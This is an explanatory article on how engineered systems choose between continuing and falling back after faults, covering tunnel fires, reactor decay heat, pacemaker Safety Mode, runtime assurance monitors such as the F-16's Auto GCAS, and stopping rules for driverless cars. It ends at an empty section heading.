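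Two fires in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long, show why railways want this option. At the time, Japanese National Railways required a burning train to stop immediately, wherever it was. In December 1969, a crew broke this rule and drove their burning train out of the tunnel. Nobody died, but the railway disciplined them. On 6 November 1972, another crew followed the rule and stopped inside. While they were trying to uncouple the burning carriage, the overhead line lost power, and the train could not move again. Thirty people died. The railway then changed its rule so that burning trains would keep going until they were out of any tunnel.

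The two fires were not identical, so the first crew's success does not prove that the second train would have got out. A train halfway through the tunnel would have needed about seven minutes to reach the exit at 60 kilometres per hour, and the fire would have kept growing during that time.

Continuing may also become impossible. On 18 November 1996, a lorry caught fire on a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel. The plan was to drive a burning train out of the tunnel, but a cab warning indicated a second fault that might derail it, so the driver stopped. All 34 people on board survived.

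When the emergency is not a fire, an override can also keep a train moving when it should stop. If a passenger pulls the handle because a wheel is breaking up, the train should stop at once, even in a tunnel. The driver needs to know why the passenger pulled it, or at least have a quick way to ask.

### The argument for continuing

In all these cases, the argument for continuing has three premises:

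1. The fault is of a foreseen kind, and what still works is enough to finish the action.
2. Little time remains in which something else can fail.
3. The fallback is worse than continuing.

If a failure while continuing would be about as bad as a failed fallback, the system should continue when

m + λt < r

Here m is the probability that the first premise is wrong in a way that causes disaster, λ is the failure rate of the remaining equipment, t is the time left, and r is the probability that the fallback ends in disaster.

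For the automatic landing, λt is about 6 in 10 million. If the system misjudged one fault in 10,000 badly enough to cause a crash, m would be about 180 times larger than λt. Shortening the remaining time would then barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of it would come from misjudging the fault. The second-failure calculation is the easy part of the argument, so the first premise deserves much more of the designer's attention.

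That premise can fail when components share a fault. The A330 normally discards an airspeed source that disagrees with the others. According to its manual, if two probes become blocked in the same way and give the same wrong reading, the aircraft can reject the correct one. Engineers may also choose not to protect against a fault because they consider it too unlikely. After Cassini's launch, the main pressure regulator in its propulsion system malfunctioned in a way its engineers had decided not to protect against, and they had to write new fault responses while the spacecraft was on its way to Saturn.

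The backup may also fail to take over. NASA reports that JPL had seen numerous supposedly redundant systems fail to switch to their backups. JPL's fault protection also usually doesn't cover design errors, and the minimum requirement is that it handle one fault at a time.

The second premise is weaker for Cassini than for an aircraft. At the same failure rate of once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a 96-minute burn is about 1 in 6,000, nearly 300 times the figure for the last 20 seconds of a landing. Continuing still makes sense because abandoning the burn would almost certainly lose the mission, which puts r close to 1. In a tunnel fire, λ is not constant. It rises as the fire spreads, because the fire can damage the brakes, the power supply and the driver's controls.

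The third premise depends on conditions that can change after the rule is written. A crew just past V1 on a very long runway may still be able to stop safely, and a tunnel may gain refuges with clean air and a separate way out. A driver approaching such a refuge may be safer stopping there than taking a burning train several more kilometres to the exit.

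## What makes a state safe

Whether a system should continue after a fault depends partly on r, the probability that its fallback ends in disaster. Up to now r has been a single number, but a fallback can go wrong on the way to the safe state, while the system is in it, or when the system leaves. A designer can check a proposed safe state with four questions:

1. Can the system reach the state with what still works after the fault?
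2. Does the state stay safe without further action, and for how long?
3. Is it safe for everyone affected?
4. Can the system leave it safely?

When the risks are small, they roughly add up:

r = a + ht + e

Here a is the chance of disaster on the way to the state, h is the chance of disaster per hour while the system is in it, t is the number of hours the system stays there, and e is the chance of disaster on leaving. The answer to the third question determines whose harm counts in each term.

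A power press with its power off does well on all four. The brake stops the slide and holds it for as long as necessary, nobody nearby depends on the press running, and the press stays still until the operator trips it again.

### A reactor that has shut down

A nuclear reactor can also stop quickly. Control rods slide into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of atoms that have already split keep decaying and giving off heat, which no control can stop. The table shows this decay heat for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power and has been running for a long time. The last column assumes the water is already at boiling point.

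| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (MW) | Water boiled off (tonnes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 195 | 310 |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 45 | 72 |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 12 | 19 |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 6 | 10 |

Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives rounder and higher figures of about 7 percent at shutdown, 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. The true values depend on how long the reactor ran and at what power. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation in 1948:

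P/P0 ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

P is the decay heat, P0 the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. The heat lasts so long because the exponent is small. The first term halves only when t has grown 32-fold.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan while three of its six reactors were running. According to *1.1 Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, all the control rods went in automatically. The plant lost outside power, but emergency diesel generators started and the cooling system kept working. The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded the generators and other electrical equipment. The three reactors were each still producing heat at more than 1 percent of full power, and all three cores melted.

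Shutting down was still the right response, since it cut heat production by more than 90 percent. But a reactor's safe state is to be both shut down and cooled. Reaching that state and staying in it for weeks depends on pumps, electricity and a supply of water as well as on the control rods.

### Aircraft and spacecraft

An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping, so its fallback is a route to somewhere it can land. As it loses height, fewer landing places remain within reach. Suppose a light aircraft whose only engine has failed glides 9 metres forward for every metre it descends. From 1,000 metres up in still air, it can reach a field 9 kilometres away. At a gliding speed of 35 m/s, it sinks about 3.9 metres per second. If the pilot circles for two minutes while trying to restart the engine, the aircraft loses about 470 metres of height, which reduces its remaining range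 by more than 4 kilometres.

In safe mode, a typical spacecraft switches off all nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for commands from Earth. It can wait only while it has enough power to stay warm and keep its radio on, and it must keep its panels pointed at the Sun to get that power. It may also have to point an antenna at Earth before controllers can help.

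Suppose a spacecraft's battery holds 600 watt-hours and safe mode uses 200 watts. Without solar power, the spacecraft has three hours to find the Sun. If it tumbles and its panels collect an average of only 150 watts, the battery must supply the other 50 and lasts 12 hours from full charge. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wants its spacecraft to stay safe for about two weeks without help, so 12 hours is far too short.

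Safe mode is least dependable when the fault is in the pointing system, because safe mode then relies on the part that has failed. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving safe mode its own simple Sun sensors and a separate way to turn the spacecraft.

### A drone that loses its link

A drone that loses radio contact with its pilot can usually return to its starting point, land where it is or hover until the link comes back.

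A drone may be unable to return home. If it flies at 12 m/s and is 3 kilometres away, it needs a little over four minutes to get back in still air, but twelve and a half against a wind of 8 m/s. In that wind, a drone with ten minutes of battery left will come down on the way. It may also hit a building or a crane that the pilot had been steering around.

Landing immediately uses little battery, but the drone may come down on a road, in a lake or among people. Hovering avoids this while the battery lasts, but it requires position data, so it is a poor choice if the same interference has blocked both the control link and satellite navigation.

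Road vehicles driven remotely by radio have a similar problem. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations in which a vehicle lost its link on an urban road and braked in a straight line. The simulations varied how hard it braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and showed that braking in a straight line could be unsafe under the assumptions used. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a reliable enough connection, so remote driving should be limited to places where the vehicle can reach an adequate stop by itself. The same rule would keep a drone away from places where returning, landing and hovering are all too dangerous.

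### Minimal, minimised and acceptable risk

When a driverless car stops in a minimal risk condition, the risk may be lower than that of the alternatives without being very low. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) therefore distinguishes minimised risk from accepted risk. A vehicle minimises risk by choosing the least dangerous option available at that moment. The risk is acceptable only if it is below a threshold, and that threshold does not rise when all the options are bad.

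Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane. Staying there has a 4 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, creeping to the hard shoulder has a 2 in 1,000 chance, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000. Creeping to the shoulder minimises the risk, but neither option is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator may face this kind of choice.

Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition is the same as a safe state. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that a draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, equated the two. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. The paper also distinguishes them and defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Unlike the ISO 26262 definition, this one does not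 require a failure.

A system whose best option is unacceptable should still take it, since anything else would be worse. The mistake came earlier, when somebody allowed the system into a situation with no acceptable way out. Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting a car's operational design domain to places where its stopping manoeuvre can end at an acceptable level of risk. This could rule out many roads that the car can otherwise drive well. They also suggest letting a damaged car continue slowly to a better stopping place, which increases the risk on the way but reduces it once the car has stopped.

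The risk a fallback adds also depends on how often the system uses it. If a fallback has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and the system needs it once in 1,000 trips, it adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per trip. If the system needs it on every tenth trip, the added risk is 1 in 100,000. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal by Gyllenhammar and colleagues to judge a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles enter it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. Average risk is useful for comparing designs, but a design with a low average can still have a fallback state that is very dangerous for the few people who end up in it.

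### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Stolte and colleagues also tried to settle what engineers mean by fail-safe and fail-operational, after finding that many papers on automated vehicles use the terms without defining them. Some researchers call a system fail-operational even if it keeps only enough function to reach a safe state. Stolte and colleagues classify a faulty system by whether it is in a safe state, whether it still does its task, and how well.

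| Term | In a safe state? | Still does its task? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Normal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Below normal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | None |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Possibly | Any |

In one of their examples, two electric motors share the work of steering a car. If one develops a fault, it stops applying force, so that motor is fail-safe. The effect on the steering depends on the other motor. Suppose normal steering needs 100 units of torque (turning force) and safe steering needs at least 60. If the other motor can supply 100 units, the steering is fail-operational. With 70 it is fail-degraded, and with 50 it is fail-unsafe. The faulty motor behaves the same way in each case, so its behavior alone doesn't show whether the car is safe.

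The terms apply to a particular combination of faults, so a system can be fail-operational for one combination and fail-unsafe for another. With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Calling the whole system "fail-safe" is a claim about all of them. Engineers usually consider only one fault at a time, which makes the analysis manageable but leaves combinations of two or more faults unclassified.

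The scheme does not account for how long a state can last. A drone that hovers after losing its link is fail-degraded until its battery runs out, and then it falls even though no new fault has occurred. The label would be more useful with a duration, such as "fail-degraded for 15 minutes".

### A pacemaker's Safety Mode

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode, which is meant to keep the heart beating if the device repeatedly malfunctions, but it has harmed some patients.

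Boston Scientific (2024) traced the problem to variations in battery assembly. These left some batteries with an unexpected concentration of lithium salts, which could raise their internal resistance as they aged. When a pacemaker with such a battery draws a lot of power, usually to communicate by radio, the voltage can drop so far that the device resets. After three resets in 48 hours, it enters Safety Mode. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Pacemaker Recall*, this change is irreversible and the patient then needs a new pacemaker.

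Safety Mode uses the same settings for everyone. It paces the lower part of the heart at 72.5 beats per minute and withholds a pulse when it detects a natural heartbeat. It detects heartbeats by measuring the voltage between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case in the chest, at a very sensitive setting of 0.25 millivolts. At that setting, the device can mistake signals from the chest muscles for heartbeats and stop pacing. Patients who depend on the pacemaker may then faint or die, though those whose hearts still beat adequately on their own may hardly notice.

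Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) reports that by August 2025, high battery resistance had put 1,360 of about 1.84 million Accolade devices into Safety Mode, or roughly 1 in 1,350. The 11 percent of devices covered by the original warning accounted for 79 percent of the cases. Age may explain some of that difference, since the warning covered older devices and the problem appears only in about the last four years of battery life.

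The overall rate is a poor measure of the danger to a dependent patient. Boston Scientific cites a study by Caughron and colleagues, who found major complications in 52 percent of the at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode. The complications included fainting, near-fainting, injuries from falls, pauses in the heartbeat and death.

Other manufacturers' fallbacks appear to have done less harm. Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, searched the FDA's database for reports from 2014 to 2024. Of 648 major adverse events, 537 involved Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, 80 involved Abbott's backup mode and 31 involved Medtronic's. These counts can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many devices entered each mode. The battery fault probably put far more devices into Safety Mode than entered the other two.

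A better comparison includes only patients who fainted. Reports described interrupted pacing or false sensing in 204 of the 354 cases with Safety Mode and in none of the 71 with the other two modes. Differences in how many devices entered each mode would not explain this, though wider publicity about Safety Mode might explain part of it. Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title, found a similar pattern for 2021 to 2024 and no major events with Biotronik's backup mode. The two studies used the same database and overlapping years, so the second adds little independent support. Both attribute most of the harm to Safety Mode's high sensitivity.

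Safety Mode does well on the first of the four questions, because a failing pacemaker can reach it and go on pacing. It does badly on the others:

- A pacemaker normally keeps enough battery in reserve for three months while doctors arrange a replacement. Safety Mode uses more power, so the reserve may run out sooner. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) adds that only an office visit or remote monitoring can reveal that a device is in this mode.
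- It is unsafe for some patients who depend on their pacemaker.
- The only way out is surgery, which can itself interrupt pacing. The device may mistake the current from an electric surgical tool for heartbeats, and pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the case out of the chest, because the case is part of the circuit.

In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the same fallback after the same fault is fail-degraded for one patient and fail-unsafe for another.

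Boston Scientific had reason to know this before the Accolade warning. In 2021 it announced a similar battery problem in its Ingenio pacemakers, and Bahbah and colleagues report that in 2023 it acknowledged pauses of about 20 seconds and three deaths. A fallback designed for rare emergencies had become a common way for these pacemakers to reach the end of their lives. The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, reports from an update to the 2021 warning that the problem affected 8 percent of devices at 9 years and 49 percent at 11.

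In August 2025, Boston Scientific released software to keep pacemakers out of Safety Mode. It tests the battery every day, warns doctors when the battery's resistance rises, and later switches off wireless communication, the function that causes the resets. For the battery fault, this is a better fallback than Safety Mode because the patient keeps the normal pacing settings. But doctors lose remote monitoring, although the monitoring website lists the patient as "not monitored" after 14 days or more.

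The first version did not always switch off wireless communication, and a nearby magnet could make it do so unnecessarily. Boston Scientific issued a corrected version in March 2026 and recommended it for all Accolade pacemakers. According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, the battery warning may still be too sensitive, which can lead surgeons to remove pacemakers too early. Some dependent patients' devices could also still enter Safety Mode during a clinic check. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. Early replacement is the most common outcome, so many of those injuries are probably the replacement operations.

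### Whether fallbacks can be ranked in advance

A designer can rank two safe states permanently if one is at least as good as the other on all four questions in every situation the system will meet. For example, a drone should land on an empty pad rather than in an unknown field if it can reach both equally easily. Such cases are uncommon. Kröger and Brettin note that a hard shoulder is usually the least risky place for a car to stop, but that even there the risk can become unacceptable as traffic changes.

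Which of two states is safer can also change with time alone. Suppose a drone that has lost its link has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone if it lands where it is, and a 1 in 10,000 chance for each minute it hovers over the same ground. If the link has a 60 percent chance of returning within the first minute, hovering for that minute avoids 0.6 in 1,000 of landing risk and adds only 0.1 in 1,000, so the drone should hover. If the link is still down after that minute, its chance of returning in the next may be only 5 percent. Hovering for another minute would then avoid 0.05 in 1,000 and again add 0.1 in 1,000, so the drone should land.

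A system that ranks its options afresh each time has to assess its situation just when its sensors or computers may be faulty. A fixed ranking is quicker and much easier to test. Designers can get some of the benefits of both by having a person choose the fallback before the system starts work. For example, a pilot can set a drone to return home when flying over a town and to land when flying indoors, where climbing to return would make it hit the ceiling.

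A pacemaker could do something similar if doctors chose its emergency settings for each patient. The device would have to store them where a reset could not erase them, and doctors would have to update them as the patient's heart changed.

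## How a system switches to its fallback in time

A good fallback doesn't help a system that starts it too late. Engineers can guard against this with runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the main controller while the system runs. The monitor hands control to a backup before the system leaves the recoverable set, the situations from which the backup can still bring it to safety.

### The monitor and the backup

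The main controller may be a person, a neural network or a large program, and it is usually too complicated to prove safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) surveys designs that avoid the need for this proof by adding a backup controller and a monitor. The backup does something simple, such as braking in a straight line, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. The monitor only has to check whether the backup would still succeed.

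The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. At each step, the monitor predicts where the main controller's next command would take the system. If the backup could still recover from there, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The proof of safety assumes that the system starts inside the recoverable set. The monitor lets through only commands that keep the system inside the set, and whenever it blocks a command, the backup takes over from a situation it can handle. The system therefore never leaves the set, whatever the main controller does, so engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the proof.

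Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because every takeover interrupts the task and relies on the backup working.

### The timing condition

Detection, switching and recovery must all finish before harm occurs. For a robot approaching a fixed obstacle, this is easiest to check as a distance. The formula is the one for a car stopping at an amber light, with the system's delays in place of the driver's reaction time:

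D = v(td + ts) + v²/2b

Here td is the time to detect the danger, ts the time to switch control and apply the brakes, v the speed and b the braking. A robot that travels at 15 m/s, has a total delay of 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs

D = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres

The monitor must therefore switch when the robot is at least 27 metres from the obstacle. At 20 metres and the same speed, the robot has not yet hit the obstacle but has already left its recoverable set.

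The formula assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the main controller is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, the robot reaches 15.6 m/s before the brakes take effect and needs about 29 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second may also detect the danger up to 0.1 seconds late, which adds about 1.5 metres unless the delay already includes that time.

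Car makers express the same requirement as a time limit. In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval runs from the start of a fault to the earliest moment it could cause a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state, or a temporary emergency mode, within that interval. Suppose a faulty steering motor would steer a car out of its lane in 0.4 seconds. If the electronics take 0.15 seconds to detect the fault and 0.1 seconds to cut the motor's power, they finish with 0.15 seconds to spare.

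The interval is harder to use when the recovery itself takes time. Suppose the robot's main controller freezes 36 metres from the obstacle. If the robot kept moving at 15 m/s, it would hit the obstacle in 2.4 seconds. The delay and braking together take 3.3 seconds, but the robot still stops with 9 metres to spare because it covers less distance each second as it slows. The brakes must be working by the time the robot is 22.5 metres away, which is 0.9 seconds after the freeze. If the designer allowed the full 2.4 seconds for detection and switching, the robot would crash.

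### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that the backup works if the robot's speed, braking, delay and distance from the obstacle match the model. Small errors in these can cause a collision. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the monitor switches at 25 metres instead of 27, and the robot hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. If the sensor is right but a wet floor reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the robot hits it at 6.7 m/s. The obstacle may also move. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers about 5 metres in the time it takes to stop.

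Engineers can build some of this uncertainty into the model. The monitor then predicts every path that could result from errors within stated limits, and switches to the fallback if any path leads to harm. To allow for both the wet floor and the sensor error, the robot would have to switch at about 35 metres. The proof covers more situations, but the robot has less room to work normally, and the proof still doesn't hold if an error exceeds the limits.

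Faults that affect both controllers are harder to deal with. If the main controller and the monitor use the same camera and it fails to detect a glass door, the main controller will drive toward the door and the monitor will not intervene. Similarly, a worn brake can keep the machine from stopping in time even if it switches to the fallback on time.

The monitor can also fail, and a second monitor added to check it would itself need checking. Supporters of Simplex prefer to keep the monitor and the switch simple enough to verify directly. Designers can also have the system check that each component is still sending signals and that incoming data are within a reasonable range.

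### Ways to build the monitor

A monitor can use a boundary engineers calculated in advance, like the 27-metre rule, or it can simulate the backup from the system's current state. A calculated boundary is quick to check, but for a complicated machine, engineers may find no boundary, or only a conservative one that rules out many recoverable situations. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but it needs more computing power, and its errors tend to grow as the predicted path gets longer.

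A simulated path has to end in a state where the system can safely remain. A car can end at a standstill, a fixed-wing drone in a circle it can keep flying, and a spacecraft in an orbit that stays clear of other objects. The simulation checks only separate points along the path. If a robot moves at 15 m/s and the points are 0.1 seconds apart, they are 1.5 metres apart, and the check can miss a post between them. To prevent this, the designer can add more points or treat every obstacle as larger than it is.

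Some backups, such as a program that searches for the best escape route, are themselves too complicated to verify. The monitor can still use such a backup if it checks each proposed route and stores the last route that passed. When the program fails to find a new safe route, the system follows the stored one.

Other monitors adjust the main controller's command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. Ignoring the delay, the robot's spare distance is

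h = d − v²/2b

where d is its distance from the obstacle. The filter lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It requires that h fall no faster than αh per second, where α is a constant the designer chooses. This limits the robot's acceleration to

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α at 0.5 per second, the robot travelling at 15 m/s may still accelerate at up to 1.25 m/s² when it is 60 metres away. At 45 metres it must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more, and at 22.5 metres it must brake as hard as it can. This gradual braking is smoother than a sudden switch to full braking, but the filter intervenes earlier and generally needs more computation.

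A system with several monitors may face two dangers at once. For example, a drone that is about to hit the ground may also be about to leave its permitted area. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but if the drone responds to the more urgent danger first, it may climb clear of the ground and cross the boundary. A combined monitor can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, though it costs more to develop.

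### Switching back and forth

A system near the edge of its recoverable set can switch repeatedly between its two controllers. Suppose the designer allowed for a delay of 0.3 seconds, but the robot's delay is usually 0.1 seconds. The monitor switches at 27 metres and the brakes take hold at 25.5 metres. By the time the robot has slowed to 10 m/s, it is 13 metres from the obstacle, which is exactly the switching distance for that speed. If the monitor now returns control, the main controller may accelerate again, and the monitor will have to take over almost immediately. Repeated switching would make the robot lurch towards the obstacle and wear out its brakes.

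Designers usually fix this by latching the backup, so that it stays in control until the system meets a separate release condition. The condition might be that the robot has stopped completely, which it would do 3 metres from the obstacle, or that a person has reset it. The designer can also require more spare distance for returning control than for taking it away. Hawkins and colleagues propose a minimum time outside the limits for the same purpose. Latching makes a false abort last longer, so the release condition shouldn't be stricter than necessary.

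### Autoware's fallback states

Autoware is open-source software for driverless vehicles. In normal operation, a software gate passes on the ordinary driving commands. When Autoware detects an abnormality, a fail-safe module chooses a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches the gate to that manoeuvre's commands. The software reports progress with four states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | No minimal risk manoeuvre is under way |
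| Operating | An abnormality has triggered a manoeuvre |
| Succeeded | The vehicle is in a safe condition |
| Failed | The manoeuvre has failed and the vehicle is still unsafe |

Autoware has two fallback manoeuvres by default. A comfortable stop is quick but gentle enough for the passengers, while an emergency stop uses as much braking as possible. Autoware can change from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop, but not back. This makes sense because a car that needs to brake hard may no longer have room to brake gently. From 15 m/s, a stop at 2.5 m/s² takes 45 metres and one at 7.5 m/s² takes 15. The rule also prevents the car from switching back and forth.

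If a manoeuvre fails, Autoware generally tries another, but by default it has none stronger than an emergency stop. The failed state prevents an operator from assuming that a vehicle has stopped safely just because the software told it to. Autoware also requests human help and recommends immediate intervention while a manoeuvre is under way. Once the vehicle has stopped, an operator responsible for several vehicles can deal with more urgent ones first.

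The succeeded state is only as reliable as the software's definition of a safe condition. Both default manoeuvres only stop the car, which may leave it in a motorway lane.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot as the main controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths happen in crashes of this kind, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or focused too long on a target.

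The system uses navigation data and a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path of a single recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain on the map, the system flies the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Another manoeuvre might sometimes work better, but engineers could verify this one in advance, and pilots trust it because it matches their training.

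In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another F-16 shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

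### Waiting until the last safe moment

Fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would spoil many attacks and training flights. The developers therefore ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

To avoid doing harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, the system stays inactive during landings, and pilots can turn it off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

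The threshold rule helps explain this order, because a false abort can do lasting harm. During development, one pilot said a single false fly-up (a recovery when no collision was imminent) would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave it unable to prevent later crashes.

To find out how long the system should wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on a limit of 1.5 seconds. A takeover with less time available than this does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

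An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 265 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. The safety buffer has to fit within that height and still cover any errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division said the system had saved at least that many when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

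Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious but less clear in other cases. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves on the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one disputed case, in December 2016, an alert sounded at 1,540 feet above the sea and the pilot recovered without the system taking control. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and probably would not have noticed the danger without the alert. Lockheed Martin followed a separate Defense Department analysis, which did not count it.

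AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues mention a "98% reliability", which may be the same estimate. The number of saves can't confirm the estimate, because that number leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and any false fly-ups.

### When the system is unavailable

Auto GCAS relies on navigation data to determine which way up the aircraft is. If that data is faulty, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks the equipment it depends on and does not act if something has failed. This follows the rule of doing no harm first, but it removes the protection when the pilot may also have lost important instruments.

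Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 in South Korea that had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after takeoff and crashed. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot the aircraft's heading and its position relative to the horizon. A single fault had deprived the pilot of information and disabled the backup, Auto GCAS. Investigators could not determine what caused the electrical failure.

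Some aircraft don't have Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a Taiwanese F-16 without it disappeared on a night flight on 6 January 2026. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that hid the aircraft's flight path and altitude. Taiwan asked the United States to speed up installation, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer. The work may not be finished until 2028. Auto GCAS might not have saved this aircraft, because the same fault could have cut off data the system needed.

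## Stopping as the fallback for driverless cars

After Auto GCAS pulls an F-16 out of a dive, the pilot continues flying, but a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. When it can't continue its trip, it usually stops. A stationary car won't run into anybody, but it may block a motorway lane or an ambulance. Engineers and regulators have found it harder to decide where a car should stop, and when it may move again, than to make it stop.

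### What the rules require

Most rules take their terms from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stop) without anyone's help.

Under J3016, the form of the minimal risk condition depends on the fault, the surroundings and the conditions the car was designed for. A level 4 car may pull out of traffic or drive back to its depot. It may also stop in its current path, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can meet the definition.

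*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) classifies the manoeuvres that bring the car to a stop. It separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and sets requirements for the two simplest types, both in a lane. These are the straight stop, in which the car only brakes, and the in-lane stop, in which it also steers to stay between the lane markings.

A car that brakes in a straight line on a bend can leave its lane. Suppose it enters a bend with a radius of 600 metres at 25 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs about 78 metres to stop, and over that distance the lane curves about 5 metres away from the car's path. Motorway lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so the car ends up in another lane or off the road.

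ISO calls for the car to stop in the safest way it can, not the quickest, and allows it to break traffic rules to do so. Once this manoeuvre has started, the driving system cannot return to normal driving by itself. Like the latch on a backup controller, this restriction prevents the car from repeatedly stopping and setting off again.

The United Nations now has a regulation as well, which its forum for vehicle rules adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks such rules, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers must show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

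The UN text uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is weaker than "minimal risk condition". The regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance, which calls for a full stop with the parking brake on and gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

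This affects what regulators will learn about bad stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE International's April 2026 comments on the draft's reporting rules. Under those rules, a manufacturer would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft did not define an unsafe place. If the final text is the same, manufacturers would not have to report a taxi that reached the condition but blocked the exit of a fire station.

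### When a bad stop counts as a failure

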